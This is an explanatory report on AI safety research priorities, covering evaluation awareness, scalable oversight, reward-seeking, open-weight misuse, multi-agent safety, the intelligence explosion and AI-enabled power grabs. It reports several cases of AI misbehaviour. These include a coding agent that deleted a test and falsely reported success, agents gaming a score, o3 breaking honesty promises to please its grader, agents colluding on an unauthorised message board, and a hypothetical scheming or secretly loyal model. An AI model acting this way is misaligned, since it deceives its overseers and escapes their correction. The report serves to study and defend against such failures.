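AI does less well at whole jobs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the actual work of staff at the research group Epoch AI. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious fault in an AI that reviews research.

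This weakness may not last long. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an earlier round in October in which the leading models met an average of 65% of the requirements for a report. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, although GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. These averages are compatible with failing every task, because a model can meet four-fifths of the requirements and still produce a report that nobody would publish.

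AI has also done some safety research already. According to OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents beat human researchers by a wide margin in April. Anthropic describes the task as finding ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Success is usually measured against the gap between the weak model's performance and what the stronger model could have achieved by training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of that gap, but they also found ways to game the scoring. In later work, Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce common failures such as deception. Claude's best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

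Unlike those experiments, much safety research has no score to improve, because it concerns future systems or depends on what a model believes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. Across 92 pairs, the best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for other researchers. The models dated from August or earlier, and each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. Even so, AI appears to be much better at carrying out safety research with a clear score than at judging which safety research to do.

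### Checking work from a system nobody trusts yet

A team that leaves safety research to AI must rely on the kind of system whose reliability it is trying to establish. The AI might make an honest mistake or find a method that scores well but does nothing useful. If it has goals of its own, it might deliberately give bad advice. In the July interview published by 80,000 Hours, Ord describes a scheming GPT-8 that helps to design GPT-9 and passes on its own goals. Each later model could then do the same, so one failure might compromise a series of increasingly powerful systems.

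People are not very reliable judges of this work either. The researchers recruited by Baig and colleagues agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time before they talked, hardly more than chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because one person had misread the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs, counting only judgements they were highly confident in. The 77% figure also leaves out pairs whose scores were close. If experts can't agree which of two plans is better, an AI could persuade many of them to accept a bad one.

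Checking also limits how much time AI can save. If people must do all the checking, and checking is a fifth of the work on a problem, AI can speed up the research at most fivefold, even if it does everything else instantly. Anthropic's search for software flaws ran into this kind of limit, although a suspected flaw is much easier to check than a claim about a superintelligent AI's motives.

Research that makes AI more powerful may face less delay than safety research, because a developer can often see at once whether a model scores better. Safety research could therefore speed up and still finish too late. Suppose that at today's pace a safety problem needs ten more years of work, and the AI that would make it dangerous is twenty years away, so the solution would come ten years early. If AI then speeds up safety research fivefold and the development of more powerful AI twentyfold, the solution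 takes two years and the danger arrives in one, so the solution comes a year late.

Researchers have proposed making AI's work easier to check by starting with problems that have testable answers and keeping the final test away from the AI. Jaffe and Sherburn showed contestants only a practice score and calculated the real one from separate data. Another AI then searched the records for cheating, and people confirmed each case it reported. They found no cheating in the final entries of the newest leading models, which they credit partly to careful task design. Anthropic used a different kind of audit on the models from its later experiments, to make sure they hadn't merely learned the benchmark. These measures are good defences against a method that only fits the test, but they give no protection against a failure that nobody has thought to test for, as Anthropic learned from its incidents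 this year.

Where no test exists, people may be able to use weaker but better-trusted AI to help them judge, though researchers are still working out how. They can also insist that models reason in language people can read. 80,000 Hours reports Ord's view that research to replace this with unreadable reasoning, in order to gain capability, could be among the most harmful ever conducted. Readable reasoning is valuable but not enough, because a monitor may accept a false claim in it, as one of Anthropic's monitors did when tested on the Mythos 5 incident.

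The most reasonable way to use these methods seems to be a gradual handover, in which people first give AI problems whose answers they can check, then use the results to build better checks before handing over harder problems. Anthropic argues that safety research needs automation to keep pace as AI begins to build itself, but also calls measuring its success "enormously challenging". If the company is right on both points, people will need AI's help but will also have to check its work.

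### The work that people should keep

If AI will soon do fifty years of research in one year, a year of human research today would bring a solution only about a week closer. People would then have little reason to spend their time on experiments with a clear score, which Opus 5.5 already runs for about a thirtieth of what an expert costs.

Some safety research has to be done before AI systems take over most of it, because the first systems to do so will already need to be safe enough for the job. Repairing faulty training tasks and finding out what a model has learned from them are therefore urgent, even though later systems could do both much faster.

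Better checks become more valuable as AI gets faster at research. Cutting checking from a fifth of the work to a tenth would raise the maximum speed-up from fivefold to tenfold. Work on better checks includes creating hidden tests and deliberately misaligned models for trying out detectors. It also includes training more people to judge research, since a model's output is of little use until someone competent reviews it. So Ord's argument for growth still applies, but only to people who will be ready in time.

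People also need to keep choosing which safety problems to study, because even an efficient researcher mostly wastes computing time when working on the wrong problem. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test the ability to choose problems, and the models that Baig and colleagues tested were poor at a similar skill.

Finally, some tasks take a long time however clever the researcher is. Apprentices need years of practice, and governments need time to build trust and reach agreements. An AI could draft a good treaty in a minute, but the governments that must sign it might still take 13 years to start negotiating. So people can't safely leave every political and ethical question until AI is ready to help.

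## Which technical problems come first?

People choosing safety problems can start from a list on which researchers from rival companies and countries largely agree. In May 2026 Singapore organised a two-day scientific meeting on AI safety, which led in July to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including academics, government scientists and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. None of them spoke for their employers.

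The writers drew on research proposals in the International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey backed by 29 governments, and on other recent lists of priorities. They sent a draft to a steering committee and to everyone at the meeting, then revised it over several rounds of comments. This process is good for finding topics that hardly anyone considers a waste of time, but it doesn't rank them. The writers acknowledge that contributors disagree about which topics matter most. They also left out research on policy.

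The agenda has four areas. Risk assessment means finding out how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers ways to specify, build and check a system so that it behaves as intended. Control means monitoring AI systems in use and intervening when they misbehave, even if they resist. The organisers made societal resilience a separate fourth area because a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had convinced them that prevention alone was not enough.

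Companies will do much of this work anyway. Customers complain when a chatbot invents facts or an agent deletes their files, so developers have a reason to prevent both. Commercial pressure is weaker for five other problems on the agenda, because customers can't see the fault or someone else suffers the harm.

### Testing a model that suspects a test

Before releasing a model, developers put it in invented situations and record what it does. These tests predict the model's behaviour in real use only if it would act the same way there. A model may act differently if it recognises or suspects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in a test of its alignment.

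A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tests and suspects a test in 96% of them. If its suspicion makes no difference, it also misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects nothing. But if it always behaves well when suspicious, all the misbehaviour comes from the other 4% of tests:

1% = 96% × 0% + 4% × 25%

That model misbehaves a quarter of the time when it does not suspect a test. The same test result therefore fits both a fairly safe model and a very dangerous one. Suspicion could also make behaviour worse. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated while it attacked real systems, and this belief may have made it more reckless.

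Anthropic has measured part of this effect. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company examines a model's internal activity during its audits and scores each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model privately treated the situation as a test and this shaped a choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little indication of how the choices changed, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests make Mythos 5.2 look safer or more dangerous than it is.

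That missing information already affects how experts interpret results. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they noticed they were being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found so much evaluation awareness in a Claude 4.6 model that it said its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

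Companies have a commercial reason to want accurate tests of skill, since a model that does well in tests and badly at work disappoints its buyers. They have less reason to look for dangerous behaviour that their tests have missed, because realistic tests cost more and finding a problem delays the release. Customers can't make up for this by demanding such tests, because few of them will ever see how a model behaves when its input suggests that it isn't being monitored.

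The goal is for a model to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. Anthropic already asks this of Claude in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. To check it, a tester could weaken the internal signs that one copy of a model suspects a test, leave another copy alone and compare what they do. Hubinger gives a reason for optimism about such methods in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. More capable models may be better at acting aligned in a test, but it isn't clear that they will be better at doing so without thinking about the test. He also suggests building tests from records of real work, though he expects models to recognise even these eventually, because the records are always somewhat out of date.

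Testers also need to start earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, whereas the attack on Hugging Face happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work itself. The argument is still sound, because testing a finished model can't prevent something that happened during development.

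### Supervising work that people cannot check

People often don't check even the work they could. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent that had to convert a set of software tests deleted a test it could not convert, then reported that the tests were converted. Its written reasoning mentioned the deletion, so anyone who read the reasoning would have known.

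Zhang could count these cases because the records showed what had really happened. Hubinger warns that counting them becomes impossible once the work is too complex for people to follow. Training rewards the answers that a supervisor approves of, so if the supervisor can't tell a sound plan from one that only looks sound, training rewards both.

Researchers call their attempts to solve this problem scalable oversight. One method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. If one AI claims that a 1,000-page contract contains no hidden liability, the other can point to a clause that creates one, and the judge then has to read only one page. The method works if lies are easier to expose than to defend, which may not be true on every subject. The Singapore Consensus warns that debate might not work for systems with superhuman abilities.

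People could also supervise a slightly stronger AI, which would supervise a stronger one, and so on. Suppose, for illustration, that people supervising the strongest AI directly would succeed half the time, and that the steps in a chain fail independently. If a chain has three steps and each works 90% of the time, the whole chain works about 73% of the time (0.9³). If each step works only 75% of the time, the chain works about 42% of the time, which is worse than direct supervision. In practice, the failures may not be independent, because related models may tend to miss the same faults.

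The best recent result probably comes from Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which AI agents found ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. But the experimenters could measure success only because they had the correct answers, and nobody has those for the work that people most need to supervise. Without the answers, the experimenters would also have found it harder to catch the agents' attempts to game the scoring.

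Companies will pay for some of this research, since better supervision also produces more capable models. The Consensus warns that developers could use methods they describe as safety research to build systems that people can't monitor. Companies have much less reason to look for faults that neither they nor their customers would notice. For example, a firm that sells AI legal advice wants satisfied clients, but clients who can't judge the advice may be satisfied with confident writing. AI companies also increasingly use AI internally to supervise other AI, although nobody has verified that the supervisors are aligned.

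A solution would have to work when people don't know the right answers. Hubinger proposes testing whole training procedures on deliberately misaligned models, whose faults researchers already know. Developers could then apply the procedures that pass to models they can no longer judge directly. He also wants to train models to report their own intentions honestly. Researchers could test a method of supervision by planting increasingly subtle faults in a model's work and checking whether the supervisor still finds them as the model gets stronger. Oversight also has to continue after training. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and covers how people audit a model before release, monitor it in use and investigate it after an incident.

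### Training that teaches models to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model can earn rewards by doing what its developers intended or by predicting what the grader, usually an automatic program, will reward and doing that. The second strategy is called reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, developers can't tell the two strategies apart by watching what the model does. The difference appears when the grader makes mistakes or when the model predicts that it won't be graded.

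In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two strategies apart. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. In the second copy's, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders valued finishing the task. Both copies then did coding tasks in which they had promised a supervisor to be honest but had to break the promise to finish. If the model sought reward, the first copy would break the promise more often than the second. If it cared only about what OpenAI's leaders wanted, the second copy would break it more often.

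| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers used documents because a capable model might disbelieve a direct statement of what its grader wanted, or treat it as a test. They also considered harmless questions of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. The model sided more with the grader as training went on, but its responses to disagreements between other authorities changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that later versions of the model were just better at learning from documents.

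In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Developers may be able to learn from the cases where it doesn't.

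A simple calculation shows how such a habit can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in half of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, then

new share = (50% × 60%) ÷ (50% × 60% + 50% × 40%) = 60%

After another round the share is about 69%. This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the same idea on AI. One of its simulations kept the reward the same and varied only how common a trait was at first and how closely it was associated with good answers. Traits associated with good answers spread, although the reward was not based on them, and traits associated with bad answers became rarer.

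Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, will favour strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking. This is unwelcome because varying the training is the usual way to correct bad habits. In an older experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. Putting the coin in different places should correct that habit. But a model that works out what its grader wants will go to the coin wherever it is, so moving the coin would not correct reward-seeking.

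Variety in training tasks could encourage reward-seeking. Suppose a developer can run 1,000 training attempts. If they all use one kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind can earn a reward in all 1,000. If the developer spreads them evenly over ten kinds, the trick can help in only 100, while guessing what the grader will reward can still help in all 1,000.

Commercial pressure discourages obvious cheating but not competent reward-seeking. A model that competently seeks reward may score just as well as one with the right motives, so a company would be paying to remove something that doesn't yet cost it anything. Companies are also greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which makes models better at paid work.

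A solution would be a training method that produces models whose behaviour doesn't depend on what they think the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues' test could track progress during training. But training a model to pass the test might only teach it to recognise the test. In some examples, when users and the grader wanted different things, models already identified the conflict as a test and chose the users for that reason. Inoculation prompting, which tells a model that some cheating is allowed, helps only partly.

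Hubinger suggests giving a model a detailed picture of a well-behaved AI, then rewarding the good traits that are easiest to check. He hopes the model would then pick up the other good traits too. He bases this on an experiment in which researchers trained a model on documents describing an AI that flattered its graders in many specific ways, then rewarded only some of those habits. The model picked up the others as well.

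### Limiting misuse of open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, change and run. Such models are useful to safety researchers and prevent a few companies from controlling all of AI, but their developers can't monitor users or withdraw a dangerous model. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

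Many of the safeguards on closed models are useless on models that people can download, because anyone who has downloaded a model can switch off the filters around it and train it to stop refusing requests. On closed models, safeguards have improved. AISI's testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a model's safeguards in general and not just for one request. Finding one took them minutes with one generation of models but several hours with the next, a roughly 40-fold improvement according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

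Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Removing material about cyberattacks lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase in the score.

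Filtering has worked better in biology. The Consensus cites a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text about biological hazards before training a model. Their model was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the dangerous knowledge as models that researchers had tried to make safe after training. Filtering probably works better in biology largely because a model can be good at most of the subject without knowing how to make a virus more dangerous, while finding a security flaw takes many of the same skills as repairing one.

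Developers can also try to make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge, but the best methods so far withstand only a few hundred steps of retraining to recover it. Testing an open-weight model as released can therefore greatly underestimate what it could do after someone retrains it to cause harm. To measure that, developers would have to do this retraining themselves before releasing the model, and few do.

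Developers of open-weight models have little commercial reason to solve this, because the victims of misuse are mostly not their customers. Moonshot still accepted a lower score, so some developers will make sacrifices. But one developer's restraint gives little protection if a rival publishes an equally capable model without similar restraint. Experiments with training data are also slow and expensive, since researchers may have to train a new model to see what a change does.

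Ideally, restoring a dangerous ability would cost almost as much as training a new model from scratch. For hacking, this may be impossible without also making the model a worse programmer. A more modest goal would be to delay misuse long enough for defenders to prepare. If they can use a closed model months before open-weight models catch up, they can look for flaws and repair them first. But the backlog of unrepaired flaws in open-source software suggests they will need much more help with the repairs.

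### Keeping groups of agents safe

Companies increasingly give a job to several AI agents at once. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) tested such teams on software and consulting tasks and found that they can act less safely than a single agent. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team made fewer checks and more often ignored problems they came across or left them to others. A developer who tests one agent and finds it careful therefore can't assume that a team of such agents will be at least as careful.

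Suppose a single agent checks for a certain danger 90% of the time. In a team of five, each agent checks only 30% of the time because it expects the others to do so. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them checks is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The team is then less likely to notice the danger than one agent working alone. It would do better only if each member checked at least 37% of the time. Five copies of the same model are also likely to overlook the same things, so the team would probably do worse than calculated.

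Srinivasan and colleagues also tried several remedies. Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Both are cheap, and a company that sells teams of agents has a reason to adopt them if carelessness spoils its customers' work, but less reason if the team finishes the job and harms somebody else.

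Agents that work for different people are a harder problem. Two agents might bargain on behalf of their users or trade against each other. Each company trains its agent mainly to serve its own users, and no company is clearly responsible for what happens when the agents interact. The Consensus gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers. It could still be unsafe among other self-driving cars, because they may behave differently from humans. Agents might also cooperate in ways they shouldn't, like the agents at OpenAI that used an unauthorised message board to cheat on their test.

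A solution would include tests of whole groups of agents before anyone uses them, and agents that cooperate without letting hostile agents exploit them. Researchers have made progress on techniques for cooperation between simpler learning systems, but nobody has yet adapted them to leading AI models. Laboratory tests will probably miss some failures, because many appear only when large numbers of agents interact in unexpected combinations.

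### Unused methods and missing methods

The Singapore Consensus distinguishes between a lack of good methods and a failure to use them. It says existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, including some prominent ones that researchers had predicted and known how to mitigate for years. For example, the science of filtering child abuse images out of training data is fairly mature, but developers have not agreed on standards, and not all of them use the filters. Researchers also know that secure systems could let outside auditors examine models without seeing a company's secrets, but companies mostly haven't built them.

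For problems like these, more technical research may be the wrong priority. Suppose a safeguard prevents 80% of a certain harm wherever developers use it, but only a quarter of them do. It then prevents 20% of the harm overall. Improving the safeguard to prevent 90% would raise the total to 22.5%, while persuading three-quarters of developers to use the existing version would raise it to 60%.

Other problems need new research, because the best existing methods would not solve them even if every company had to use them. No one can yet prove that a model that suspects it is being tested will behave the same way when it has no such suspicion. No one can reliably supervise work that humans can't understand, remove reward-seeking from a model that scores perfectly, or permanently remove hacking skills from a model whose weights are public. Safe interaction between agents with different owners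 also needs research, whereas a company that runs its own team of agents can already appoint a safety lead.

Among the problems that need a discovery, developing informative tests has the strongest case for coming first. A researcher who thinks she has fixed reward-seeking in a model has to test the model to find out, and if it detects the test, an ineffective fix could look successful.

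## Which institutional problems cannot wait?

Even if researchers learned to build AI that reliably does what its owner wants, people would still have to decide who may own it, what a president may order it to do, and whether it has any rights. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people must settle some of these questions before such AI arrives, because afterwards they may have too little time or power to do so. Their argument starts with an estimate of how fast events could move.

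### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers who would make the same contribution. They estimate its growth in four steps:

1. The computing power available for running AI models, called inference compute, grows about 2.5-fold a year. This figure comes mainly from the number of Nvidia chips in use.
2. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. In late 2022 GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text). By early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop in less than three years.
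3. If companies use both gains to run more copies of the same model, the number of copies grows 2.5 × 10 = 25-fold a year.
4. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

At these rates, AI research would grow from 1% of human research to 100% in about 17 months. A year after that, people and AI together would be doing 13 times as much research as when the two were equal. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI research will probably match human research within two decades, and perhaps within a few years.

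Progress grows more slowly than research effort because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate one another's work. Using a standard economic model of these effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that achieving a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to rise about 600-fold, nearly doubling every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, the largest training runs have stopped growing by the time AI matches people, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. AI research effort still grows about ten-million-fold in the following decade, a thousand times the 10,000-fold requirement.

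People would not think any faster in such a decade. If twentieth-century history had run ten times as fast, the United States would have gone from starting the Manhattan Project to bombing Hiroshima in three months, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, he and his colleagues would probably have taken a much riskier course.

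### How well does the estimate hold up?

The figure for computing power has held up. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Publications* (November 2026) reports that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. The capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and on the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. But OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI expects that once the two companies use a much larger share of that supply, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make more chips.

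The tenfold fall in running costs is less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper, and step 1 already counts part of that effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue for their figure on the grounds that a tenfold improvement in training should make models about ten times cheaper to run. But in a footnote they cite research on language models that implies it takes a fourfold improvement in training to halve the running cost. By that rule, a tenfold improvement would make models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, close to the lowest estimate above. AI research effort would then grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold.

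Eightfold growth would still be more than enough, since growing 2.5-fold a year reaches 10,000-fold in a decade. The conclusion depends much more on whether running extra copies is like hiring extra researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that it is, but acknowledge room for disagreement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, which is how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing power on the tasks it can do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The 25-fold figure leaves out capability. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, which would be impossible if people still had to do more than a tenth of the work at their present pace, however many copies of the AI were running.

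AI is still far from doing nine-tenths of research, but its share is rising quickly in at least one field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Forethought as well as university researchers.

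Chan and colleagues also examine what would happen if AI did all the research on improving AI software. Progress would speed up if each doubling of research effort more than doubled the software's efficiency. Historical data from three areas of AI research put the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort between 1.2 and 1.9. If it stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten times as fast within about a year and a half. However, a training run can take three months or more, and the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow the research.

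*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines how the time between AI generations limits growth in capability. If each generation takes three months to build a successor twice as capable, capability rises 16-fold a year, which is very fast but steady. In some economic models, growth instead becomes infinite by a fixed date. Ord shows that this requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero. His result counts against the most extreme forecasts but is compatible with a century of progress in a decade.

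The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that philosophers who expect AI to become vastly more intelligent than people give too little support for the growth they assume. MacAskill and Moorhouse need a weaker assumption, because their argument requires only a very large number of AIs that match good researchers. But they extrapolate from less than three years of price data to a decade or more, so Thorstad's objection partly applies to them too. The compressed decade is a serious possibility, and nobody has shown that it is the likely outcome. Much of the preparation they propose would take few resources, so it could be worth doing even if that outcome is fairly unlikely.

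### "Aligned AI will solve the rest"

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the objection that alignment is the only problem worth working on now, which would make nearly all this preparation pointless. According to this objection, if superintelligent AI is badly misaligned, it will take over and no other problem will matter, and if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve their other problems.

They accept this reasoning for many problems. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand this year will have achieved little if AI can soon search much faster. They would also mostly leave nanotechnology and techniques for altering people's preferences until later, because both will probably come late in the intelligence explosion, though they want a few people to become experts in them now. In their view deferral fails under four conditions:

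- **The problem comes before the helpful AI.** An AI that can spread persuasive falsehoods may arrive before one that can help a government deal with them.
- **The opportunity closes early.** Governments are setting the first rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules could affect how many drones countries build later.
- **Institutions need years.** Politicians serve terms of several years, and treaties can take much longer to negotiate, as the talks on autonomous weapons show.
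- **Agreement is possible only while nobody knows who will win.** A country that might lose the race to superintelligence has a reason to promise to share power, and one that has already won does not.

Early work can also let institutions benefit from AI sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse complain that British and American officials who handle sensitive matters can't easily use the best publicly available models. Changing the rules on buying software and protecting data takes time, and officials need practice before they can tell good AI advice from bad.

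The objection is wrong because whoever controls the aligned AI may want to use it to seize power rather than to solve the other problems.

### Sharing power before anyone has won

The fourth condition is easiest to see with numbers. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that the United States and China promise, before either has superintelligence, that whichever wins will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything.

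This is true of anyone with diminishing returns, for whom the first tenth of the world's resources is worth more than the last. A common way to represent this is to take the square root of the share. A sure 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45. A 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2 × √1, or 0.20. If one country has an 80% chance of winning and the two agree to split everything 80 to 20, both do better than by racing:

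| | Value of racing | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Country with an 80% chance of winning | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Country with a 20% chance of winning | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The leading country gains much less, which may explain why leading countries are rarely keen on such agreements. But any split that gives the leading country between 64% and 96% would leave both countries better off than racing.

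Overconfidence can make a deal impossible. If each country thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%, and no split can satisfy both. With these preferences, they cannot agree once both put their own chances above about 71%. A government also gains nothing from a deal if it values the second half of the world as much as the first, or if it cares mainly about being dominant.

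An agreement that both sides want can still fail, because the winner has no reason to honor it. Once a country has won, keeping everything is worth 1 to it, while handing over a fifth leaves it with a value of 0.89. No court could enforce the agreement as it would an ordinary contract, because the winner would be stronger than any court. Fear for its reputation won't restrain the winner either if it no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

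MacAskill and Moorhouse say that making such a promise credible is very challenging, but they hope AI can help. For example, two countries might build military AI that cannot break the treaty. Both would have to trust that system before the race ended, since the winner could otherwise replace it. A less ambitious approach is to make sure the losers keep some power. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries. Allies could then put pressure on a partner that broke its word, but this would do little to enforce a promise between the United States and China.

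### Seizing power with AI

A dictator today needs soldiers, police and officials, and they can refuse to obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies. Forethought's list of its papers, *Our research*, summarises three ways they think this could happen. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. Or a few officials could keep AI's superhuman skill in strategy, hacking and weapons design for themselves, and use it to gain power until they could take over.

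This problem clearly meets the first condition. A group that seized power would also control the better AI that came later, so nobody else could use that AI to restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before the danger of AI taking over by itself, because taking over is easier for an AI that has powerful people helping it. The problem also meets the fourth condition. Almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government. Once it is clear who stands to gain from AI, those people will have a reason to oppose any limits.

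Chan and colleagues point out that AI might instead spread widely enough to keep powerful people in check. But ownership of the hardware is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five American technology companies owned 63% of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. This is only weak evidence of a danger to democracy, because the five companies compete and rent out much of their capacity.

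Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to forbid such uses, check their models for secret loyalties and give several outside parties access to their best systems. They want governments to buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. In a separate Forethought paper, Stefan Torges focuses on the military, the intelligence services and the police. Legislatures largely can't see how these bodies use AI. He proposes laws on how governments may use AI and more oversight between branches of government. AI researchers also have some influence, since they can refuse to work for a company that crosses an agreed line. MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to organise soon, because they will lose most of this influence when AI can do their jobs.

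Auditors still need research on how to find a hidden loyalty in a model that may suspect it is being tested. Developers still need research on what an AI should do when a president gives it an order that may violate the constitution, and how sure it must be before it refuses. Soldiers can protect against such orders by disobeying them, and that protection would be lost if an AI that never refused took their place. But an AI that refused too readily would take decisions away from an elected government.

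The remedies can also work against one another. Merging all advanced AI development into a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would put enormous power in a few hands. Giving more people access to the best models limits the power of those at the top but makes it easier for others to misuse the models. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with badly designed powers to slow AI research could use them against every company except its favourite. MacAskill and Moorhouse would postpone very little work on this problem, apart from some of the technology for making promises binding.

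### Losing influence a little at a time

People could also lose control without anybody seizing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this scenario, known as gradual disempowerment, from a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues. Companies, governments and cultural institutions voluntarily hand over one task after another as they find that AI does it better than people. Each step looks sensible, but together the steps leave people with hardly any say. If institutions handed over 10% of their remaining decisions every year, people would be making about 12% of them after twenty years. Rohin Shah's 10% estimate of the risk did not cover this outcome.

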